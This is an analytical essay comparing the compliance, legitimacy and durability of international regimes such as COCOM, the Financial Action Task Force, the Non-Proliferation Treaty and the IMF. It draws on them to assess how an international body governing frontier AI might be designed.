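### COCOM: a club with a veto for every member

COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports to communist countries, was a club of this sort. It began work in January 1950 under an informal understanding rather than a treaty, and it had no power to punish anyone. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes how it worked. Members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with possible military uses. They argued mostly about the third, which included computers, jet engines and machine tools. Each government then applied the lists through its own export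 licences.

The rule of unanimity favoured strictness, because an item stayed on the embargo list until every member agreed to remove it. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to Moscow had to ask for an exception. Delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests, and any one of them could refuse.

In practice, members approved more and more exceptions. Their value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation. The United States had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo, yet its own companies accounted for about half of the exceptions, 2,178 of 4,423 between 1971 and 1975. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives an innocent explanation, that the Americans led the world in computers, which were among the items most often on the list. But a sale that the committee has approved is not a breach, so a regime that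 grants many exceptions can keep a good compliance rate while its rules restrain less and less.

American aid held the group together at first. In 1949 the aid to Western Europe was worth almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Congress had passed the Battle Act, under which countries that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc would lose their aid, but no president ever used it. The threat alone may have been enough, or presidents may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with their allies. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* does not establish which explanation is right.

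Members also had little to lose by complying. Trade between the two blocs was small to begin with, which made the controls easier to keep, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*

#### The Toshiba–Kongsberg breach

The best-known breach began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four machines for shaping ships' propellers. COCOM forbade the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once, and these moved along nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had only two axes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, got a licence for the computers that controlled them by claiming that the computers were for simpler equipment. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four machines at $17.4 million. Toshiba Machine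 sold four more, with five axes each, in 1983.

The machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track. Estimates of the cost to the American navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the true figure is largely unknown. The sales did not become a public scandal until 1987. By one account, an employee of the small Japanese trading firm that had arranged the deal reported it to COCOM after trying to blackmail his colleagues. By another, American officials inferred the sales from the quieter submarines. COCOM had no inspectors of its own and relied on licensing officials who believed what the companies told them.

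COCOM could not punish the companies either, so Japan and Norway did. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Members of the US Congress proposed bills to punish both firms. Reagan's administration opposed compulsory sanctions and argued in a September statement that the real problem was weak national controls, which allied governments had to fix (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress still passed a trade law in 1988 that barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years.

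By then the threat of sanctions had already had an effect. In January 1988 the members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly, partly to calm Congress, according to a press report of the time, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes how a working group drew up a common standard for licensing and enforcement, which the members promised in June 1990 to meet in full by the following April. In return for stricter enforcement, the 1988 meeting also shortened the list of controlled goods, as Downs and colleagues would lead one to expect.

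In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, although several European governments had already agreed to take part in building it. According to the National Academies, the attempt damaged commercial relations and gave the United States a reputation as an unreliable supplier.

#### Did the controls achieve anything?

Lind and Mastanduno (2025) conclude in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that COCOM clearly failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal. It may have helped the West keep its lead in military technology. In 1978 the Pentagon official who ran the American controls estimated that the electronics controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years, though he was not a neutral judge. The Soviet Union got much of what it wanted through smuggling, spying and purchases in third countries. Lind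 and Mastanduno think it stayed behind mainly because its economy could not use what it obtained well. They argue that Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology, so the same amount of leakage would matter more today.

COCOM ended on 31 March 1994. Its members had lost their common enemy, worried about losing business to competitors and, according to Lipson (1999), felt that the United States dominated the committee too much. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia and other former targets and lets each member decide what to export.

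### The Financial Action Task Force: a club that reaches outsiders

COCOM's rules applied only to its members, but the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, also changes the laws of countries that have never belonged to it. Its forty recommendations tell governments, for example, to make laundering a crime and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Its 40 members are 38 governments, including those of the United States and China, and two regional organisations. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to their own members, and together the network covers more than 200 countries and territories.

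A review begins when experts from other governments visit a country. They grade its laws against each recommendation and its results on eleven outcomes, such as whether the police confiscate criminal money. The members discuss the report, adopt it by consensus and publish it. A country with bad enough grades usually has a year to improve. If it does not, the task force agrees on a reform plan with the government and puts the country on a public "grey list" until it has carried out the plan. The worst cases go on the "black list". The task force asks every country to treat dealings with these states as high-risk and, for some, to take measures against them. In late 2025 the black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

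The grey list does not oblige banks to act, but they react anyway because a payment from a listed country takes more checking and may bring trouble with their own regulator. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

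The task force took Pakistan off the grey list in 2015 and put it back in 2018 because its controls on terrorist financing were still weak. Over the next four years Pakistan completed 34 reforms, and its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for terrorist financing. The task force removed it from the list again in October 2022. Listing got the government to comply while it lasted, but the earlier reforms had not held up after Pakistan came off the list in 2015.

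It is much less certain that all this has reduced money laundering. By the task force's own count in 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how such rules work in practice. They posed as consultants and wrote to several thousand firms in more than 180 countries, asking them to set up companies whose owners could stay hidden. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had come under heavy pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

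Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the anti-money laundering system affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and costs businesses over a hundred times what governments recover. His figures depend on rough guesses about how much money criminals handle, and they leave out crimes that the rules discouraged. But even if the share affected were ten times higher, the effect on crime would be small compared with the change in the law.

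The task force finds it hard to enforce its standards against powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on who owns companies. The country's other grades were good enough to keep it off the grey list, and Congress did not pass a law to address the problem until the beginning of 2021. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from that law. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2023, but the members have not agreed to Ukraine's request to blacklist Russia.

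An AI body could copy the reviews and the lists. Reviewers could grade how well a government supervises its laboratories, and a bad grade might worry investors, insurers and foreign customers. They would probably react less strongly than banks do, because regulators fine banks heavily for handling criminal money, while companies that buy software from a badly supervised laboratory face no comparable fines.

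### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most important test of compliance among treaties open to every state, because it requires states to forgo the most powerful weapon there is. About 185 states have joined it as countries without nuclear weapons since it took effect in 1970. Roughly nine of them worked towards a bomb while bound by the treaty, though historians disagree about which secret projects were serious. That count includes Taiwan, which lost its formal place when most governments recognised Beijing but still accepts inspections.

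| Member and year of joining | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1969 | Secretly tried to enrich uranium | UN inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Syria, 1969 | Built a hidden reactor suited to making plutonium | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
| Taiwan, 1970 | Worked secretly on plutonium in the 1970s and 1980s | The United States forced it to stop, in 1977 and again in 1988 |
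| Iran, 1970 | Did weapons research, mostly before 2004, and hid enrichment sites | Unresolved; a 2015 deal limited enrichment, the United States left the deal in 2018, and Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025 |
| Romania, 1970 | Secretly separated a little plutonium | The work ended with the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 |
| Yugoslavia, 1970 | Ran a secret programme from 1974 | The government gave it up in 1987 |
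| Libya, 1975 | Bought enrichment equipment on the black market | It renounced the programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States |
| South Korea, 1975 | Had begun a programme before it ratified | It stopped in the later 1970s under American pressure |
| North Korea, 1985 | Secretly separated plutonium | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

About 95 per cent of the members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty never tried to build a bomb, and only North Korea succeeded. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no state has built a bomb while under the treaty and its inspections. That is true, but it makes the treaty look slightly more effective than it was, because North Korea made its first plutonium as a member. The inspections also missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

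The treaty's procedures did not end any of these programmes by themselves. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the Council decides how to respond. American pressure, war, bombing or a change of government did more to end the programmes. Tarja Cronberg, in a collection from the European Leadership Network (2026), asks whether the treaty can survive this reliance on force.

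#### Would the others have stayed away anyway?

A list of breaches cannot show how many weapons programmes the treaty prevented. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) credited it with doing much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy had predicted some twenty nuclear powers by the mid-1970s, but in 2005 there were eight, and more states had given up weapons programmes than had begun them since the treaty took effect. This suggests that the treaty helped, but Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong for other reasons. Three of the four states that gave up weapons they already had (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) had inherited them from the Soviet Union.

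Some members also gave up much more than others by joining the treaty, a difference that a single compliance rate does not show. Fiji gave up nothing, while West Germany, Japan and Sweden could all have built a bomb.

Statisticians call the underlying problem self-selection. Suppose that, of a hundred countries, eighty have no interest in nuclear weapons and twenty are tempted. All eighty join the treaty, and so do ten of the tempted ones. Half of the tempted members and half of the tempted outsiders then start a weapons programme. Five of the ninety members, fewer than 6 per cent, have now sought a bomb, compared with five of the ten outsiders. The treaty appears to have worked very well, even though it has not changed any country's behaviour.

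Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated from each country's circumstances how likely it was to join, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to do so. In a given year, the estimated chance that a country would be pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. Of thirteen earlier studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

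CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible estimate so far but doubts that any such method can settle the matter. A government that secretly wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it. Two countries that look alike in the data may therefore have different intentions, and the one less interested in a bomb is more likely to join. Researchers also have few cases and uncertain dates, so reclassifying one or two programmes can alter a result. In the treaty's favour, Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their conclusion. The treaty probably prevented some programmes, but the sixfold figure is best read as an upper estimate.

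A treaty can be useful even if it mostly separates states by what they already intend. Kaplow (2015) argues that several such institutions together give other governments information that changes how they act. A state that joins a treaty, accepts additional inspections and restricts its own exports reveals more about its intentions than one that only signs.

Kaplow's later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), argues that a regime can have both strict rules and wide membership. Governments hesitate to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same, so signs that the regime works encourage them to join. The book draws on membership data and on Australia's and Switzerland's decisions to ratify. If he is right, strict rules can attract members when each state's main fear is that others will cheat. That condition fits governments worried about losing control of frontier AI,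 but it fits governments that mainly want to catch up much less well.

### American pressure and the suppliers' club

The nuclear treaty is open to every state, but the treaty was not the only reason its members complied. Nicholas Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018; discussed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019) examines what American sanctions contributed. Once a country had started a weapons programme, sanctions ended it in only three of 22 cases. Miller argues that this figure misses most of their effect, because the threat of sanctions works mainly by deterring governments from starting a programme, and those that start one anyway are the most determined.

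Miller says a threat deters a government only if the government believes it and depends on the United States for trade, aid or protection. Laws that Congress passed in the mid-1970s made the threat believable. Taiwan and South Korea relied on American protection, and they gave up programmes they had started before those laws. North Korea, which had little to lose, did not give up its programme. The United States also applied its policy unevenly. It eased pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 because it needed Pakistan's help, and Pakistan went on to build a bomb.

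Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, objects that Miller leaves out the Soviet Union. If the United States had let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same. Neither would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so each did better by restraining its own side. On his account, the explanation is partly American dominance and partly an understanding between two hostile powers.

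In *A subtle call to greatness*, Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland put more weight on dominance. During the Cold War, states outside the treaty could escape pressure by playing one superpower against the other. After 1991 they could not, and the campaign against proliferation grew stronger. Each account can be true of its own period. The position of frontier AI is closer to the Cold War, since a country that rejects American conditions may be able to turn to China.

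The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters of nuclear technology then began to meet in London, and in 1978 the group published common rules. Members would sell certain items only to countries that accepted inspection and promised not to use the items for explosives. The National Academies' list of early members includes the United States, the Soviet Union, and both East and West Germany. Unlike COCOM, the group included rivals, and it controlled goods that outsiders could not easily make.

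Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tended to close gaps in its rules after a scandal. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, they agreed to supply reactors only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through middlemen in several countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the 1992 rule, although the group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test and India had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

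The suppliers' group and the American sanctions laws date from the same few years, so it is hard to say which did more, as Julia Macdonald, another of Miller's reviewers, points out. The same difficulty applies to the treaty, which was only a few years old at the time. States that gave up the idea of a bomb in the later 1970s were responding to all three at once.

### What made members comply

Whether a body restricts its membership explains little about how well its members have complied. COCOM and the Financial Action Task Force both restrict membership, but COCOM's members found ways around their own rules, while the task force got countries that had no vote in it to change their laws. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is open to every state, and nearly all its members have kept to it, partly because most of them did not want nuclear weapons.

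Leverage explains more of the compliance, and it worked on countries that depended on whoever held it. Early COCOM members needed American aid, Pakistan needed foreign capital, and Taiwan needed American protection. The United States could probably use access to its chips and models similarly to hold many governments to AI safety rules, as long as those governments had no good substitute. None of these cases shows a leader making an equal rival comply. The closest parallel is the Soviet Union, which restrained its own allies and took part in the suppliers' group because it gained from doing so.

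The members of a universal body have enforced a demanding rule on oil tankers without a hegemon in charge. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but crews largely ignored it for more than twenty years. Downs and colleagues, drawing on research by Ronald Mitchell, report discharges of three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the UN's maritime agency instead required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would no longer mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect.

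Two changes account for the difference. Inspectors could easily see a ship's tanks, whereas they could not watch the ship at sea. Any port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner some $20,000 a day, and no government had to persuade the others to act first. American power still helped to create the new rule, because the United States had pushed hard for it and threatened to impose it alone, but once the rule existed every country with a port could enforce it.

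An AI agreement could borrow this method by giving every member the power to keep a model off its market until the model has passed a test, as Hassabis proposes for the United States. A government could use that power against American and Chinese companies alike, without Washington's permission. The power would not cover a model that a laboratory trained secretly for its own use, because the laboratory would not need to bring it to market.

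## Legitimacy: whose rules are accepted

The Financial Action Task Force gets countries that have no vote in it to change their laws, so a body with enough leverage can get compliance without much legitimacy. An AI safety body would not have that leverage over the United States or China. It would also need willing help from many smaller governments, which would help more readily if they believed it had a right to ask.

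### Where legitimacy comes from

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf argued that people might accept the European Union's authority because they take part in its decisions or because it solves their problems. Later researchers applied this distinction to international organisations. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) refined it by asking whether both an organisation's procedures and its results are democratic, competent and fair. An organisation could give every member an equal say and still share out the benefits unfairly.

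Governments and their publics can disagree about whether a body is legitimate. Researchers usually measure public belief by asking people how much confidence they have in an organisation. They have to infer governments' beliefs from conduct, which is ambiguous evidence. A government that obeys the IMF in a crisis, for example, may do so only because it needs the money.

Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in autumn 2016 to find out what raises public confidence. They asked about the UN's work on military conflicts, its work on climate change, and the IMF. A control group only rated its confidence, from 0 to 10. Everyone else first read a short favourable statement, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. The statements were assigned at random, so the difference in ratings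 from the control group shows a statement's effect.

| What people read about the organisation | Rise in average confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| It has good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| It takes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| It takes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| It gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

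All six survey statements raised confidence, but the one about an equal say, which supporters of a universal body stress most, raised it least. When Dellmuth and colleagues analysed security, climate and the economy separately, an equal say had no statistically significant effect in any of them, although smaller effects are harder to detect in a third of the data. The effects are modest, and reading one sentence in a survey is a weak substitute for years of news about an organisation.

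Dellmuth and colleagues also cite Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. The two results are compatible, because people respond more strongly to bad news than to good. A visible veto may reduce confidence in an organisation more than equal votes would increase it.

Giving a body extensive authority can also reduce trust in it. In *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, a chapter of a 2023 book, Dellmuth and Tallberg report that people trust an organisation less when they hear that it has extensive authority over its members. An AI body that could inspect laboratories and halt training would have to overcome this distrust. Its legitimacy would also depend on what governments say about it. According to *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, an experiment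 with almost 10,000 people in three countries, criticism and praise from national governments and civil society groups change opinions more than an organisation's own messages do, and criticism has more effect than praise. A president who calls AI oversight a "globalist scheme" can therefore probably damage trust in a new body more than the body's own messages can restore it.

### The IMF: almost everyone belongs, but votes follow money

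The IMF has 191 members, but their votes are very unequal. Members share about 5.5 per cent of the votes equally, and the rest depend on each member's financial commitment, called its quota. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, enough to block decisions that need 85 per cent, including changes to quotas and to the Fund's founding articles. Loans and most everyday matters need only a simple majority, which the United States cannot block alone.

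China's voting share has fallen far behind its economic weight. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) puts China's share of the world economy at 3.6 per cent in 2000 and 17.7 per cent in 2024. China has about 6 per cent of the votes, the largest such gap of any member. The American voting share is also lower than the size of its economy would suggest, because the United States chose to give up votes to make room for new members while keeping enough to block major decisions.

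In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double the quotas and give emerging economies more weight. China's share of the votes would rise from under 4 per cent to about 6, making it the third-largest member. Part of the package needed an 85 per cent majority, so it could not pass without the United States. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016.

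During the delay, in October 2013, Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which lends for projects such as railways and power stations. It opened ten days before the IMF reform took effect. China has 26.4 per cent of the votes, and major decisions need three quarters, so China can veto them, as the United States can in the IMF.

The Congressional Research Service reports that observers widely credit China's dissatisfaction with its voting share as one of its motives for founding the new bank. The timing fits, and in 2015 Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, blamed Congress for pushing China towards its own bank. But China wanted a quarter of the votes, far more than the reform would have given it. The new bank also competes more directly with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank than with the IMF, and China had other reasons to found it,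 such as work for its construction companies and influence over its neighbours. The delay probably mattered mainly because it gave China a good argument to make to other governments, which could see that Washington was holding up a reform it had negotiated.

China has stayed in the IMF and, besides its regular commitment of about $40 billion, has pledged about $63 billion in supplementary funds that bring it no extra votes. It accepts the Fund enough to help finance it but does not rely on it alone. Some Western governments have similar reservations about the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China led the effort to create. The United States never joined, and Canada suspended its participation indefinitely after the bank's communications director, a Canadian, resigned in 2023 and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the institution.

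An AI safety body could hardly copy the IMF's formula, because if votes followed computing power, the United States alone would have about three quarters of them. A founder could accept a smaller share, as the United States did at the IMF, but its legislature should not be able to delay every later adjustment. Members could agree at the start on a rule for recalculating votes every few years. The IMF has not solved the problem of later adjustments. According to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, the next planned increase in quotas would leave the American share and veto unchanged.

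### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, to keep nuclear weapons for the time being. In return, Article VI commits the treaty's members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but none of the five states has given up its arsenal or set a date for doing so.

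The members without nuclear weapons raised this complaint again at the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments from the final document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the later drafts dropped both a reference to promising never to use nuclear weapons first and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

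The conference ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The immediate cause each time was a dispute between particular states. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to wording about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. The grievance over disarmament weakened the text and made many governments unhappier, but it did not directly prevent agreement.

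#### Did the grievance weaken compliance?

After the conference Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the five nuclear states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the five did not. The record only partly supports this warning. The members that secretly worked on a bomb seem to have done so mainly because they feared an enemy or wanted regional power. North Korea, the only state to leave the treaty, blamed American hostility. Fewer members began weapons programmes after the superpowers cut their arsenals, as Nakamitsu's argument would predict, but the end of the Cold War and stricter inspections could explain that equally well.

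The grievance has had a clearer effect on new obligations. After inspectors missed Iraq's programme, the IAEA introduced an additional protocol in 1997 that lets them look for undeclared sites. More than 140 states have accepted it. Brazil has not, and declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear states made progress on disarming. Brazil still keeps its original promise not to build a bomb. The evidence suggests that an unequal bargain does less damage to the rules members have already accepted than to later attempts to tighten them.

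Special rights for the United States and China could seriously weaken a regime for frontier AI, which would have to tighten its limits often as training methods improved. Governments that tolerated those rights at the start might refuse the stricter inspections needed five years later.

#### The prohibition treaty

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing or using them and applies the same rules to every member. It took effect in January 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and another 25 signatories, together more than half the world's countries (Kawasaki 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). Almost all of its members have stayed in the older Non-Proliferation Treaty.

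No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them. The treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, produced a joint declaration. The governments also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund to pay for that help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty may help turn opinion against nuclear weapons, as its supporters hope, but it has not led to the dismantling of any warheads.

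States that want strict limits on frontier AI could likewise end up with a treaty whose procedure was hard to fault but which neither the United States nor China had signed.

### Does a larger membership win public support?

The prohibition treaty has many members but lacks the states that matter most for its purpose. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used an experiment on climate treaties to test how much the public cares about membership. They described it in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012) and published the results in 2013. They surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and each person chose one treaty from each of four imaginary pairs. The treaties varied at random in their cost, how countries shared it, how many countries took part, what share of world emissions those countries produced, who monitored them and the penalty for missing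 a target.

A treaty with 80 countries was 9 percentage points more likely to be chosen than an otherwise similar treaty with 20, and a treaty with 160 was 15 points more likely. The first 60 extra countries added about 0.15 points each, and the next 80 added about half as much each. Raising the cost from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income reduced support by 10 points, which would cancel the gain from going from 20 countries to 80. People also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to monitoring by their own governments, and preferred small penalties to none or large ones.

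Two further results help explain why the number of member countries matters. The gain from having 160 countries was about 20 points among people who strongly supported climate cooperation and about 9 among those who did not. This suggests that many wanted more members because they expected the treaty to work better. The effect was also almost twice as large among people who, in a game with real prizes, gave more when others gave more. They may have thought it unfair to pay while other countries did nothing.

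Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reports that better treaty design turned majority opposition into majority support in three of the four countries. In the United States, it raised support from 29 to 47 per cent.

Public support for an AI safety body could follow the same pattern, since people may not want their own companies to slow down while foreign ones race ahead. But two countries hold most of the compute, whereas every country produces greenhouse gases. A person who cares about results might reasonably prefer an AI agreement among 20 countries that included the United States and China to one among 160 that left both out. Bechtel and Scheve found that covering a larger share of emissions also raised support for climate agreements, though less than including more countries did.

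### Whom the public would trust with AI

In the largest recent experiment on AI rules, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

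Respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, and international over national rules by about 3. Those in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. The 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and the Americans had no clear preference. The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in war.

The two publics whose governments matter most are thus the least interested in international rules. But the experiment cannot settle the dispute over leadership, because "international" could mean either a coalition led by Washington or a body open to every state. It also did not cover the risk of losing control of frontier models, where people might want international rules more.

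Neither the Chinese nor the American government follows its public closely. China founded WAICO and advocates worldwide cooperation, although Chinese respondents prefer national rules. The United States rejects global governance, although many Americans seem open to sharing control. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Yet 72 per cent of all respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. A body with many members and an American in charge might suit them.

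A body led by the United States would suit other countries less. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries by the American pollster Pew Research Center, people trusted their own country most to regulate AI (Combs, 2025, *AI anxiety*). Among foreign regulators, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. In parallel surveys in the United States and China, Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that people in each country trusted their own government most and the other's least. People who saw AI as good for society and favoured international cooperation trusted more of the parties involved, including the rival country.

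American standing has probably fallen since Pew asked about AI. *China overtakes the United States in global favorability*, in The Standard, reports a survey of more than 42,000 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026, which found that people viewed the United States more favourably than China in only six. But people can view a country favourably without trusting it to write rules for AI. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, in The Next Web, reports a poll of 15 countries in which clear majorities in 11 thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but China was not the country people trusted most. A body led by either power would start at a disadvantage that a European or jointly chaired body might avoid.

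### Is a universal body more legitimate?

Broad membership helps, as supporters of a universal body argue. It raised public support in the climate experiment, and most of the publics in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey favoured international rules. But almost every state belongs to the IMF and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and dissatisfied governments still set up alternatives to both, partly because the terms of membership were unequal. Admitting every state does not make the rules acceptable if a few members have privileges that the rest cannot remove.

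Giving every state a vote might also reduce public support for an AI body if it made the body much slower. In the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues, efficient decisions raised confidence almost twice as much as an equal say. If a body spent years agreeing on how to define an incident while AI agents broke into hospitals' computer systems, it would lose the support of people who had joined it in the hope of protection.

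How much legitimacy a body loses by failing to act seems to depend on what its members use it for. The president of the 2026 nuclear conference, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime, but no state has left the treaty because of the failed conferences. Inspections continue between conferences, and governments rely on them to learn what their neighbours are doing. The prohibition treaty does not yet offer its members a similar service. An AI body open to every state would therefore do well to start with something useful to all of them, such as prompt warnings about dangerous models, which it could provide even while members argued about limits.

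Special rights for the United States and China may still be unavoidable in any body that limits training. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five members with special rights promised to negotiate disarmament but accepted no deadline and no inspection of their warheads, so the other members have never been able to hold them to anything definite. An AI agreement could make special rights less offensive by letting the founders' vetoes expire after ten years unless the other members renewed them, and by opening American and Chinese laboratories to the same inspectors as everyone else's.

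## Durability: which bodies last

A promise to give up a veto after ten years matters only if the body is still working by then. Many international organisations close within two decades, and others stay open long after they have stopped achieving much. A US-led body has the added risk that the United States could break the rules, stop paying or leave.

### How international organisations end

Most researchers count a body as an international organisation only if it has at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite a count of 561 such organisations created since 1815, of which 218 no longer exist. Members formally dissolved 58 of these, replaced 61 with successors and merged 40 into other bodies, while 48 lapsed through inactivity. The 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about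 half ended within two decades of their founding.

Wide membership seems to help organisations last. In the same data, European regional organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Of the 47 organisations that existed when the First World War began, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it, and the survivors had on average twice as many members as those that ended. But successful organisations also attract members, so wide membership may be partly a result of success.

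Security organisations were the most likely to end, and technical ones were among the least likely. According to *What Kills International Organizations?*, outside shocks are a leading reason that organisations end, and such shocks can remove a security organisation's purpose. A frontier AI body would do technical work when it wrote tests and security work when it checked limits, so its work on tests might well outlast its work on limits.

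Debre and Dijkstra examined 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 to see whether an organisation's design affects its survival. Of these, 36 had died, 16 had given way to successors and nine had joined other bodies. The size of the secretariat mattered most. Their fullest estimate for the years since 1945 implies that organisations with more than 50 staff had about a ninth of the risk of death of smaller ones. Only four of the large organisations in the sample died, three of them after great upheavals: the Rhineland Commission after Germany rearmed, the League of Nations after the Second World War, and the Soviet bloc's economic council after the Cold War ended.

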